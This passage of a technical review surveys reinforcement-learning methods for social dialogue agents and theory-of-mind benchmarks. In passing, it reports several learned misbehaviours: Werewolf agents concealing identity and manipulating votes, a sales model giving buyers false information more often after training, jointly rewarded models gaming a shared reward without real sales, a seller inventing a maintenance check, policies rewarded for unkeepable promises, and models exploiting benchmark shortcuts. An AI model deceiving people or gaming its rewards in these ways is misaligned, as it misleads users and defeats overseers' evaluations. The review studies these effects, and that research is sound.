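SOTOPIA-RL achieved 6.3 percentage points more of its goals than the untrained model, but its relationship change was 5.1 points lower. This is surprising because it had improved relationships in Yu and colleagues' own tests. With Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, relationship change rose slightly, from 23.5 to 26.0, but with Qwen3.5-35B it fell from 32.1 to 17.8. Behaviour cloning also scored lower than the untrained model with Qwen3.5-35B, at 22.3. SOTOPIA-RL begins with cloning, which may have caused part of the drop.

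SocialRL improved both measures, but its lead over the rival methods calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues retrained those methods themselves. They also name only one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same model probably judged SocialRL in both training and testing. However, human ratings of 100 conversations agreed closely with the automatic scores.

The judge counts a goal as achieved only if it can quote the partner agreeing, so a polite "that sounds nice" is a failure. In one scenario, Ethan wants Benjamin to take faster turns in a board game without offending him. The untrained model told Benjamin to take his time, and Benjamin then set himself a one-minute limit. The judge gave Ethan 0 because Ethan hadn't raised the problem. SocialRL's policy proposed a timer, agreed to Benjamin's suggestion of ninety seconds and scored 1. Relationship change was the same in both conversations.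 However, Benjamin had opened the second conversation by inviting Ethan to call a timer, so SocialRL's policy had an easier start.

Most of SocialRL's gain came from the process rewards. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, it achieved 63.3 per cent of its goals, compared with 53.2 per cent when trained on the outcome reward alone and 52.5 per cent before training. ArCHer also relies on the outcome, which may help explain its poor result. Removing goal advancement from the process rewards lowered goal achievement to 55.3 per cent. Removing relational attunement lowered goal achievement by only 1.5 points, but relationship change fell from 51.6 to 40.1. With the best constant weights, goal achievement was 60.9 per cent, so adapting the weights to the conversation added 2.4 points.

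### Group conversations and the headline gain

Wang and colleagues also tested SocialRL on the benchmark from *AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which it had not trained on. Mou and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn scenes from film and television scripts into 245 templates, then filled each with five casts to make 1,225 scenarios. A scenario can have more than two characters, and a character can have several goals. Some characters have private information, which the others must infer without asking directly.

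SocialRL raised the share of AgentSense goals that Qwen2.5-7B achieved from 58.4 to 66.7 per cent, and raised the model's relationship change from 35.9 to 42.7. On the same two measures, SOTOPIA-RL reached 64.1 per cent and 38.9, ArCHer 55.9 per cent and 34.6, and GPT-5.5 91.7 per cent and 49.0. Some of SocialRL's benefit therefore carries over to new kinds of scenario. The SocialRL results cover only goals and relationships, so they don't show whether the model became better at inferring private information.

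The choice of model affected goal achievement more than the training did. SocialRL raised the score by 21.8 points for Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the four models it trained, but by only 1.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Without training, Llama already scored 86.0 per cent, far above the trained Qwen2.5-7B.

SocialRL's main result is an average gain of 9.2 percentage points on four benchmarks. The gains were 10.7 points on *SOTOPIA-π* and 9.6 on AgentSense, both measured as percentages of goals achieved. On the original SOTOPIA scenarios, where the goal score runs from 0 to 10, the gains were 0.93 points for the full set and 0.71 for SOTOPIA-hard. Wang and colleagues multiplied these two gains by ten before averaging all four.

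These numbers measure different things. A ten-point gain on *SOTOPIA-π* means that the speaker achieved one more goal in ten. On SOTOPIA, it means that the average goal score rose by one point, for example from 5 to 6. That could happen without any more clear successes. The 14 hard scenarios also count twice because the full set includes them. Without Gemma, which gained the most, the average gain would be about 6.4.

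The average also doesn't show that some scores fell. On SOTOPIA-hard with GPT-5.5 as the partner, SocialRL lowered Qwen3-8B's goal score from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma's from 7.05 to 6.22.

### PPO and GRPO over many turns

The process rewards worked much less well with GRPO than with PPO. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same rewards with a multi-turn version of GRPO, and the model achieved 53.4 per cent of its goals with GPT-5.5. This was 9.9 points lower than with PPO and barely above the untrained model.

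They attribute the difference to GRPO's baseline. Suppose two conversations about the blanket reach the fifth turn. In the first, William is about to agree, so the expected reward is 0.9. In the second, he is angry, so it is 0.2. PPO's value network can subtract a different baseline for each conversation, but this version of GRPO subtracts the same one from both, say 0.55. If both conversations then go as expected, the fifth utterance gets credit of 0.35 in the first and −0.35 in the second, although neither utterance changed the expected reward.

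These errors cancel out over many conversations, but they make each update noisier. If $U_m$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the utterance at turn $m$, the extra variance is approximately

$$\Delta=\sum_m\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert U_m\rVert^2\big(V(s_{m-1})-\mu_0D_m\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average reward per turn and $D_m$ is the discounted number of turns left, so $\mu_0D_m$ is GRPO's baseline. The difference in the inner brackets is large when conversations at the same turn are in very different states.

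The derivation assumes large groups, an ideal value network and turns whose errors are nearly uncorrelated. If the value network's errors add more variance than $\Delta$, GRPO could be less noisy. The argument also doesn't apply to SOTOPIA-RL. It compares 16 replies to the same history, so their average is a suitable baseline.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to shop online and to solve a box-pushing puzzle. Training with GRPO often collapsed suddenly. PPO was more stable, and it worked better still when each turn was treated as one step. They argue that a value network working token by token has to handle two very different kinds of step, because the state grows by a single token within a reply but by a whole block of text from the environment between replies.

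Song and colleagues, however, kept GRPO and reported better results than with PPO in their dementia simulations. Their method ranks the patient's improvement at each turn against other conversations at the same turn, then adds a ranking of the conversations as a whole. Measuring improvement removes some of the differences between states that cause problems for GRPO. But the PPO model in their comparison received all the rewards combined into one number, so the better results may come from how they combined the rewards.

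### One model in every role

SocialRL trains one speaker against fixed partner models. In OMAR, the self-play method from *One Model, All Roles*, the same model plays every participant, so the partners change as the policy is trained. All participants speak at the same time in each turn and see each other's messages before the next one. Each participant receives its own reward at the end of the conversation.

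Jiang and colleagues use PPO because GRPO's comparisons require independent samples, and the participants in a conversation are not independent. If Mia scored 8 and William scored 6 in the same conversation, GRPO would give them advantages of 1 and −1. If they found a compromise worth 9 to each, both would get 0, the same as if they had quarrelled and scored 2 each. GRPO would therefore penalise whoever did worse but not reward a good compromise.

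OMAR first calculates an advantage for each turn, as in Mia's example. It then places that advantage at the end of the turn as a reward and repeats the calculation over the turn's tokens. Mia's offer to take turns would end with a reward of 0.585, and each token in the offer would get its own advantage. This two-stage method makes the advantages much less noisy than carrying the final reward back through every token of the conversation in a single pass.

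The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on SOTOPIA, with rewards based on GPT-5's scores for all seven dimensions. When goals conflict, a model can improve without its self-play scores rising, so they tested the trained model in an arena, in 100 conversations with the original Qwen2.5-7B. For comparison, they also had a model trained with SOTOPIA-RL talk with the original. OMAR's model did moderately better on the SOTOPIA dimensions and showed larger gains on measures such as empathy, persuasion and seeking compromise. GPT-5 also judged these tests, which may have favoured OMAR because SOTOPIA-RL had learned from GPT-4o's ratings.

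Some of the compromises also depend on promises that nobody can check. In one conversation, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam wants to eat healthily. Alex suggests fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The episode ends before then, so the policy can earn a reward for the promise without having to keep it.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to play Werewolf. The werewolves know one another and try to avoid detection, while the villagers vote to eliminate suspects. Players on the winning side receive a reward of 1 and those on the losing side receive 0, with a 25 per cent reduction for anyone eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent when the trained model played their role. Their opponents were probably the untrained model, as in the SOTOPIA arena. Training failed without a supervised start and a filter for poor utterances.

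Jiang and colleagues also report how often players showed particular behaviours.

| Behaviour | Surviving players | Eliminated players |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves concealing their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Werewolves manipulating the vote | 43% | 26% |
| Werewolves helping one another | 41% | 32% |
| Villagers protecting players with special powers | 32% | 14% |
| Villagers recognising deception | 51% | 34% |

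These percentages compare players who survived with players who didn't. They suggest that the behaviours are associated with survival, but they can't show that training made the behaviours more common, because they don't compare trained models with untrained ones. They also don't prove that the behaviours helped players survive, since a werewolf who survives longer has more chances to manipulate a vote.

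### Two models that learn together

When one model plays every role, an update for one side also changes the other. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two separate models together. The models train on the same conversations, but each has its own reward and learns only from its own utterances. The method uses GRPO, comparing a model's reward in one conversation only with that model's rewards in other conversations from the same scenario. To keep training stable, each model sometimes talks to an older version of its partner, and the two models can update at different rates.

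The researchers tested IB-RL on the game from *Deal or No Deal?* using Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often negotiations ended in a deal. The first two models trained against a fixed partner, while the last two trained together.

| Training | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
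| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, first model | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, second model | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The model trained against Qwen shows the danger of a fixed partner most clearly, since its rate fell by 30 points with DeepSeek. The model trained against DeepSeek did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which was not used in its training, than with DeepSeek itself. It failed mainly with a copy of itself, so training with a strong fixed partner may be enough for dealing with other strong models. The IB-RL models also lost about 26 points when paired with copies of themselves, which suggests that they had partly adapted to each other.

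More deals did not mean proportionally more points. If failed negotiations count as zero, the first IB-RL model averaged about 5.7 points out of 10 with DeepSeek, and the model trained against DeepSeek averaged 5.3.

The other test was a sales call. One model tries to get a car buyer to add the company as a contact on the messaging app WeChat, and the other plays the buyer. The seller's reward depends mainly on the outcome, but the buyer's depends on behaving realistically, so the buyer has no incentive to refuse every request. GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training, then played 500 buyers in three calls each. IB-RL succeeded in at least one call with 89.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 84.6 per cent for the best model trained against a fixed buyer. Together with the figures for two and three successes, these results imply that about 59 per cent of IB-RL's individual calls succeeded,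 compared with 53 per cent of the other model's.

Separate rewards were essential to this result. When both models received the same reward, the share of buyers with at least one successful call fell to 38.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that the models had settled into patterns that raised their shared reward without producing real sales. Adding variety by training a seller against three fixed buyers didn't work either. That seller reached 64.2 per cent, less than the sellers trained against one.

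A smaller seller with four billion parameters also succeeded more often after IB-RL (53.4 per cent) than after training against a fixed buyer (37.2 per cent). But it gave buyers false information in 28.6 per cent of calls, up from 9.7 per cent.

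## Training a planner to steer the speaking model

Reinforcement learning on a model's own utterances can degrade its language, as Lewis and colleagues found when both of their negotiators learned at once. One way to avoid this is to keep the speaking model's parameters fixed and use rewards to train a separate planner, which chooses the aim of the next utterance before each turn. Mia's planner might choose to ask what bothers William about sharing, and the speaking model would then word the question. The planner's choice is also easier than the speaking model's, because there are far fewer useful plans than possible sentences.

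### Choosing from a list of strategies

The simplest plan is a strategy chosen from a fixed list. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPDPP, which has 11 strategies for bargaining, eight for emotional support and five for tutoring. At each turn, RoBERTa, a small language model, reads the conversation and picks a strategy. The system looks up a written instruction for that strategy and adds it to the input of GPT-3.5, which writes the reply.

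The planner, a RoBERTa model, first learned to predict the strategies that annotators had labelled in human conversations. It was then trained in simulated conversations of up to eight turns, with GPT-3.5 as speaker, partner and judge. After each exchange, the judge answered a multiple-choice question about the goal ten times, and the answers were averaged into a score. Once the score passed a threshold, the conversation ended and the planner received the score as its reward. Each earlier turn carried a penalty of 0.1, so these rewards encouraged finishing quickly, whereas SocialRL's process rewards could encourage delay.

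In the table, the buyer's share is 1 for a deal at the buyer's target price, and 0 for a deal at the seller's target price or for no deal.

| Method | Bargaining: deals | Bargaining: buyer's share | Emotional support: success | Tutoring: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 without a planner | 38.3% | 0.16 | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Planner trained on human labels only | 66.5% | 0.23 | 73.1% | 79.6% |
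| Planner after reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 0.34 | 84.6% | 84.1% |

In bargaining, the buyer completed fewer deals after reinforcement learning, but its average share per completed deal rose from 0.34 to 0.55, calculated by dividing the average share by the deal rate. GPT-3.5 was the judge in both training and testing, so some of these gains may reflect its biases. However, human annotators who compared replies from 100 conversations also preferred PPDPP overall to three other methods.

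PPDPP's planner stops learning once training ends, so it can't adjust to an unusual partner. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of strategies but continues learning while the system is in use. A small network predicts each strategy's reward from the conversation so far, and the method adds up these predictions in a running score $S_k$ that favours recent turns. It then picks strategy $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta S_k}$, so it mostly uses promising strategies but still tries others. A judge scores each turn, and the network learns from the score.

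Li and colleagues report improvements of 17 per cent in SOTOPIA's overall score and 84 per cent in its relationship score. The second figure is hard to interpret because relationship scores can be close to zero, where a small gain is a large percentage. The method also needs a judge for every turn of a real conversation.

### Steering with numbers instead of words

A list may not contain the strategy that a situation calls for. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Action Tokens*, replaced it with a vector of 64 numbers. Their speaking model was a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which they kept fixed. It produces an utterance in four steps:

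1. Llama reads the conversation, and its last layer produces a vector that summarises it.
2. The planner, a small neural network, converts this vector into 64 numbers.
3. A fixed matrix expands the 64 numbers into two prefix tokens, which go in front of the conversation. These have the same form as Llama's internal representations of words but need not correspond to any real words.
4. Llama reads the prefix and the conversation and writes the utterance.

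If $e$ is the conversation, $g_\theta$ extracts the summary, $\pi_\phi$ is the planner and $W$ is the matrix, then the utterance is

$$q_n \sim f_\theta\big(\cdot \mid \pi_\phi(g_\theta(e))\,W \,\Vert\, e\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is Llama and $\Vert$ joins the prefix to the conversation.

The researchers first trained the planner and matrix to reproduce Llama's ordinary utterances, so that the prefix initially had little effect on what Llama said. They then fixed the matrix and collected 10,000 conversations while adding random noise to the planner's 64 numbers. A second network, the critic, learned to predict the future reward from the summary and these numbers. Because the numbers vary continuously, the researchers could calculate which small change would raise the critic's prediction and train the planner to make it. This stage took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, not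 counting the time to collect the conversations.

The reward combined SOTOPIA's seven scores, which GPT-3.5 assigned in training and GPT-4 in testing. Each conversation lasted three rounds. With an ordinary Llama 2 as the partner, the planner raised the overall score from 3.24 to 3.59, while GPT-4 scored 3.53. Each score has a standard error of about 0.14, so the lead over GPT-4 could easily be chance, and the gain from 3.24 is only about 1.8 times its standard error. With Llama 3 as the partner, the score rose from 3.25 to 3.73, which is stronger evidence.

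One of the paper's examples raises doubts about what the score measures. Two roommates, Donovan and Isabelle, have to divide three books, two hats and a ball. Without the planner, Donovan dismisses the items as "just stuff". With it, he discusses how many points each item should be worth, and he and Isabelle agree on the values. Li and colleagues describe this as better for both roommates, but the conversation ends before the pair decide who gets what.

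A small planner has limited influence over the model, partly by design. In early tests, using more prefix tokens made the language worse. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) extends this kind of steering to models that also process images.

### Writing strategies in plain language

In *EPO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write strategies of up to ten words for another model. In a negotiation over a used car, its strategy for the seller was to "create urgency and offer slight flexibility for the deal". GPT-4o, speaking for the seller, then mentioned other interested buyers and accepted a lower price.

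After each training conversation, GPT-4o reads the transcript, the strategies and the final goal score, and lists the strategies that were critical to the goal. A critical strategy gets a process reward $r_t$ of 1 and any other gets 0. The weight of each strategy in the policy gradient is

$$A_t=\frac{R_t}{\max_k R_k},\qquad R_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i r_{t+i},$$

with $\gamma=0.99$. If only the second of Mia's three strategies was critical, the weights are 0.99, 1 and 0. The first strategy gets nearly full credit because it came before the critical one.

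As with SAVOIR's rescaled rewards, the best strategy in a failed conversation still gets the full weight, here 1, if GPT-4o marks at least one strategy as critical. The final score therefore affects training only by influencing which strategies GPT-4o marks as critical.

In self-play, the planner advises both speakers, and the researchers train it again on the new conversations. The gains shrank after the fifth round. The table shows goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard when both speakers receive strategies from the same source.

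| Source of the strategies | GPT-4o speaking | Llama 3.1 70B speaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 4.98 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 6.50 | 5.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.73 | 6.45 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with process rewards | 7.20 | 7.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, with process rewards and self-play | 7.78 | 7.48 |

With GPT-4o speaking, most of the improvement came from training the planner, since strategies from the untrained Llama added only 0.23 points. Training on the final goal score without process rewards gave 6.95. GPT-4o both chose the critical strategies and judged the test, but this doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the score rose slightly, from 7.20 to 7.36, when Qwen2.5-72B chose the strategies instead.

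When only one speaker had the trained planner, that speaker's goal score was lower than its partner's, especially in competitive scenarios. Liu and colleagues suggest that the speaker revealed its strategies in what it said and the partner exploited them. The score of 7.78 therefore measures how well two speakers do together when both have the planner, not one speaker's advantage over an opponent without it. The two speakers' results may come from finding compromises.

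### Choosing how much to reason

A model can also plan for itself by writing out its reasoning before it speaks. In their work on adaptive social learning, Wang and colleagues compared cloning with GRPO and trained a model to choose how much to reason at each turn. Their method, AMPO (adaptive mode policy optimisation), has four modes.

| Mode | What the model writes before its utterance |
|---|---|
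| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The partner's intention, a suitable speaking style and a draft reply |
| 3 | The above, plus a review of the conversation, its goal and the current situation, and a strategy |
| 4 | The above, but with several strategies, a simulation of how each would turn out, and a combined conclusion |

The model first learns the modes by imitating a stronger model. When it was then trained with ordinary GRPO, it came to use mode 4 for almost everything. AMPO adds a second advantage that compares the modes. If the replies in a group earn different rewards, this advantage is higher for modes with higher average rewards. It favors shorter modes only if every reply earns the same reward, so a mode that is slightly better but much longer still gets the higher advantage.

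The trained model used mode 4 in 53 per cent of the first four turns, when the goal was usually still out of reach, and mode 1 in half of the turns from the fourteenth onwards.

With GPT-4o as the partner, AMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's goal score on SOTOPIA-hard to 7.50. SOTOPIA-RL scored 7.17 with the same speaker and partner, but its developers, Yu and colleagues, consider the comparison unfair because AMPO uses more than 640 tokens per utterance. Wang and colleagues, who developed AMPO, report an average of 647.

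In their self-play tests, a model trained only on mode 1 scored 7.08 with 101 tokens per turn, while AMPO scored 7.85 with 647. Reasoning therefore added about 0.8 points but used roughly six times as many tokens. Always using mode 4 took 972 tokens and scored 7.62. General-purpose reasoning models without social training scored below GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the partner, OpenAI's o1 scored 6.65 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.20, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself.

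### Planning compared with direct fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues argue that a separate planner works better than fine-tuning one model to plan and speak. Using reinforcement learning, they trained Llama 3 8B to write both the strategy and the utterance, and it scored 6.81 on SOTOPIA-hard. The same model scored 7.20 as a planner with GPT-4o speaking, so the difference may be due to the stronger speaker.

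Wang and colleagues compare the methods more fairly, with the same speaker for each and GPT-4o as the partner. The table gives their goal scores on SOTOPIA-hard.

| Method | What training changes | Qwen2.5-7B speaking | Llama 3.1 8B speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 5.90 | 6.21 |
| PPDPP | Planner | 6.76 | 6.30 |
| Dialogue Action Tokens | Planner | 6.78 | 6.18 |
| EPO | Planner | 6.81 | 6.91 |
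| Cloning | Speaker | 7.15 | 7.14 |
| Cloning, then GRPO | Speaker | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| AMPO | Speaker | 7.50 | 7.68 |

Fine-tuning the speaker led to higher scores than using any of the planners. The fine-tuned models had the advantage of reasoning before they spoke, but SOTOPIA-RL's 7.17 without reasoning is also higher than any planner's score with Qwen. EPO can still help a speaker whose partner has no planner, even if that partner scores higher.

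Planners are more useful when a developer can't fine-tune the speaker, as with many commercial models. EPO's planner was trained on conversations in which GPT-4-Turbo was the speaker, but it also helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. PPDPP's written instructions could work with other speakers too, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this because they retrained the planner for each one. The prefix in Dialogue Action Tokens works only with the model it was trained for, and the developer needs access to that model's internal computations.

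Training a separate planner doesn't necessarily take less compute than training one model to both plan and speak. EPO with self-play took about 1 hour 50 minutes on four graphics processors, compared with 1 hour 11 minutes for reinforcement learning on a single model that did both. During a conversation, EPO runs a second language model before every utterance. Dialogue Action Tokens adds only a small network and a two-token prefix, although Llama has to process the conversation both with and without the prefix.

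An advantage of written plans is that people can read them. In the car negotiation, EPO advised the seller to mention recent maintenance, and the seller then claimed that the car had just had a thorough check, though the scenario mentions no such check. A developer could have caught this advice before the seller spoke. PPDPP's labels are also readable but less specific, and nobody has worked out what the 64 numbers in Dialogue Action Tokens mean.

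### When the speaker doesn't follow the plan

Reading the plan is of little use if the speaker doesn't follow it. EPO deliberately allows the speaker to override a strategy, which limits the damage from bad advice but can cause training to reward advice the speaker ignored. Suppose Mia's planner recommends taking turns, but the speaker demands the blanket and William gives in. A reward based on the outcome would make the planner more likely to recommend taking turns.

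Even if the speaking model follows the plan, it may still have to make the important decision itself. PPDPP's bargaining strategies don't specify a price, so the speaking model has to choose one. When the speaking model was Llama 2 or Vicuna, both open models, the buyer got a larger share than with GPT-3.5 but reached fewer deals.

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* by rewarding the speaker for following the plan. They train one Qwen2.5-7B model to write a strategy and then, in a separate step, an utterance based on it. For each selected strategy, the model writes several utterances, and a judge scores how much progress each would make towards the goal. If the variance of these scores is above a threshold, the utterances are rewarded for progress. Otherwise, a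 judge rewards them for how closely they follow the strategy.

The model scored 7.32 per cent higher than GPT-4o on goal completion in SOTOPIA. But the reward for following the strategy applies only when the choice of utterance has little effect on the goal. If demanding the blanket scores much higher than the planned offer to take turns, training still favours the demand.

Speech systems have a similar problem. In *Latent-IM* (2026), a controller predicts the next conversational move, such as a question or an acknowledgement, and steers a speech model's internal activity to produce it. The controller could not always make the model perform the moves it predicted most confidently. Leaving the model unsteered when the predicted move was a reply raised the system's rate of carrying out its chosen moves from 0.67 to 0.75.

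## Whether reward training alone produces a model of the partner's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires, and people use it to predict and explain what others do. Psychologists often test it with a story about a false belief. In one story, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. A child who understands that Maxi's belief differs from the facts expects him to look in the blue cupboard. A question about what Maxi thinks is first-order, and one about what he thinks someone else thinks is second-order.

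Mia would be using theory of mind if she worked out that William dislikes sleeping close to other people and offered to take turns with the blanket for that reason. A policy that makes the same offer may not have worked out anything. Three claims about the policy need separate evidence:

- It acts as if it knew what William wants.
- Its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads the conversation, carry information about what William wants.
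- It uses that information to choose its words.

A policy that always offers to take turns would seem perceptive with any partner who happens to like the idea. Activations can also carry information that has no effect on the output. For example, after reading that William doesn't want to be close to Mia, the network probably retains some trace of the remark, even if the trace doesn't affect what it writes next.

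### What the training methods supply

*SOTOPIA-π* selected conversations by goal score alone and left explicit modelling of theory of mind to future work. It suggested that a model could learn to form a mental model of each new partner.

SOTOPIA-RL and SocialRL both hide the partner's goal from the policy. In SOTOPIA-RL, Yu and colleagues also chose not to have the policy write out its reasoning before it speaks, so any inference it makes about the partner must happen inside the network, where nobody can read it.

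SocialRL's process rewards include one for relational attunement, but Mia could earn it by repeating William's remark that he is cold. The reward model is given the scenario, both characters' personas, Mia's goal and the conversation, but not William's goal, so it couldn't check a belief about that goal even if Mia stated one. Wang and colleagues report that their policies can be rigid when a partner does something unexpected, and they name opponent modelling as future work.

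None of these three methods rewards a correct belief about the partner.

### Why rewards might still force some inference

A policy may need to infer a hidden goal to earn a high reward. Suppose William refuses to share a blanket in every training episode, half the time because he dislikes closeness and half the time because he fears that one blanket won't cover two people. Offering to take turns gives Mia a goal score of 8 in the first case and 2 in the second, while offering to huddle together gives her 2 in the first and 8 in the second. If Mia always makes the same offer, she averages 5. If William's remarks let her identify his reason 80 per cent of the time, she can average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. Training would then favour a policy that distinguishes the two cases, even though Mia isn't directly rewarded for identifying William's reason.

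Reward training pushes a policy to distinguish between partners' states of mind only when the difference changes the best thing to say. If taking turns satisfied everyone, the policy would gain nothing by learning why. It could also learn to offer to take turns whenever the word "close" appears. In the *GameTalk* experiments, the policy trained with the leverage reward won more games of rock-paper-scissors even though its predictions of its opponent got worse.

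SOTOPIA-RL's knowledge reward more directly encourages the policy to find things out. When Yu and colleagues used it alone, the judge's knowledge score rose sharply but the goal score barely changed. Rewarding only believability, which has little to do with finding things out, gave the same goal score. Either the policy made little use of the extra information, or the information had little bearing on its goal. The knowledge score also doesn't measure whether the speaker has understood its partner.

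Better behaviour doesn't show whether a model has learned to represent its partner's mind either. The higher ratings for empathy and compromise in OMAR, and SocialRL's gains on AgentSense, measure what the models said and achieved. A model can make a sympathetic remark without representing its partner's mind, since some remarks, such as sympathy about the cold on a freezing night, suit almost anyone.

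### Recognising a mental state and acting on it

Even a model that can identify a mental state may not use it to predict or judge behaviour. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM*. They had language models write 3,600 short stories and kept the 1,147 that every annotator judged valid. In one story, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains mouldy crisps, and Mary carries it to the cashier. The tested models answered three questions about each story, in this case whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

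| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 25.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question. The lower scores on behaviour mean that the models usually predicted that Mary would report mould she couldn't see, as if she knew what the reader knows. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models, including GPT-5, identified more than 95 per cent of the mental states but also did much worse on behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, did best on behaviour, scoring 84.1 per cent.

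The gap may partly reflect the design of the test. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model could score 100 per cent on the first question by always answering "no". This makes a high score on that question weaker evidence of understanding.

A model might fail to predict a character's behaviour because it can't reason from the character's belief to their action, or because it can but doesn't do so unprompted. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found evidence in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that the second explanation accounts for much of the problem. Llama 3.1 8B identified 99.4 per cent of the mental states in *SimpleToM* but predicted only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2 per cent without any training.

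The improvement didn't always extend to other uses of the same belief. When the researchers instead showed Llama an answered question from the same family of scenarios, its behaviour score rose to 66.0 per cent, but its judgement score fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. SOTOPIA-RL's policy gets neither kind of reminder, whereas Hwang and colleagues' method, ToMA, has the model write down mental states before it speaks.

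### Forecasting a conversation from mental states

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real dialogues instead of stories. The dialogues come from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. In one task, a model reads part of a dialogue and identifies a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, it sees only a description of those six states and picks the continuation that fits them. Both tasks offer four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives the range of scores across the three kinds of dialogue.

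| Model | Inferring mental states | Forecasting the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27–35% | 7–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |

Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that language models can do both tasks. When Yadav and colleagues gave its reasoning to a weaker model, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the weaker model's score on counselling dialogues rose from 6 to 60 per cent. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7 per cent. The researchers masked references to the answer options, but the text still contained the steps that eliminated wrong answers, so the Mistral model may have inferred some answers from those steps.

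The low scores don't prove that the other models can't use mental states. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so scores near 10 suggest that something about the wrong options led the models to choose them. When the researchers replaced these options with unrelated dialogue, GPT-5's score on counselling rose from 15 to 95 per cent. People also agreed less about the forecasting questions than about the mental states, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the forecasting questions. They used only 20 questions to check whether experts could do the task. A professional counsellor got all of them right, and one of the researchers got 80 per cent, the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

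The forecasting task in *DialToM* also omits the conversation, which a dialogue policy always has. Yadav and colleagues removed it because models could otherwise pick the option that stayed on topic, and scores rose as they restored it. Removing it makes *DialToM* a stricter test of reasoning from mental states, but a less direct test of what a policy does in conversation.

### Rewarding correct answers about mental states

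If a goal score rewards theory of mind only indirectly, rewarding correct answers about mental states should work better. Early results looked impressive. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on Hi-ToM, a collection of stories in which characters move objects and leave rooms. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 84.5 per cent, compared with 69.0 per cent for GPT-4o. A model with half a billion parameters improved from 24 to 86 per cent on fourth-order questions, which have the form "what does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks?", although it was trained only on questions up to the third order.

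Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, give reasons to distrust such gains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three datasets, including Hi-ToM. Scores on the training datasets rose sharply, but scores on OpenToM, which they left out of training, stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the untrained model reasoning step by step. Training the model on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs in a set of conversations also did not help it list who knew what in those conversations.

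The pattern of scores on Hi-ToM was odd as well.

| Training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The trained models did better on questions about more deeply nested beliefs, even though these should be harder to follow. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that the models could use a shortcut, because the correct answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. This rule alone scores 95 per cent on Hi-ToM, and 99 per cent on third- and fourth-order questions. The researchers found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

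Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on datasets without known shortcuts. The table shows the model's results on OpenToM, with a separate column for questions about a character's attitude. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and Grant moves them out of his reach, and the model has to identify how Matthew feels about it.

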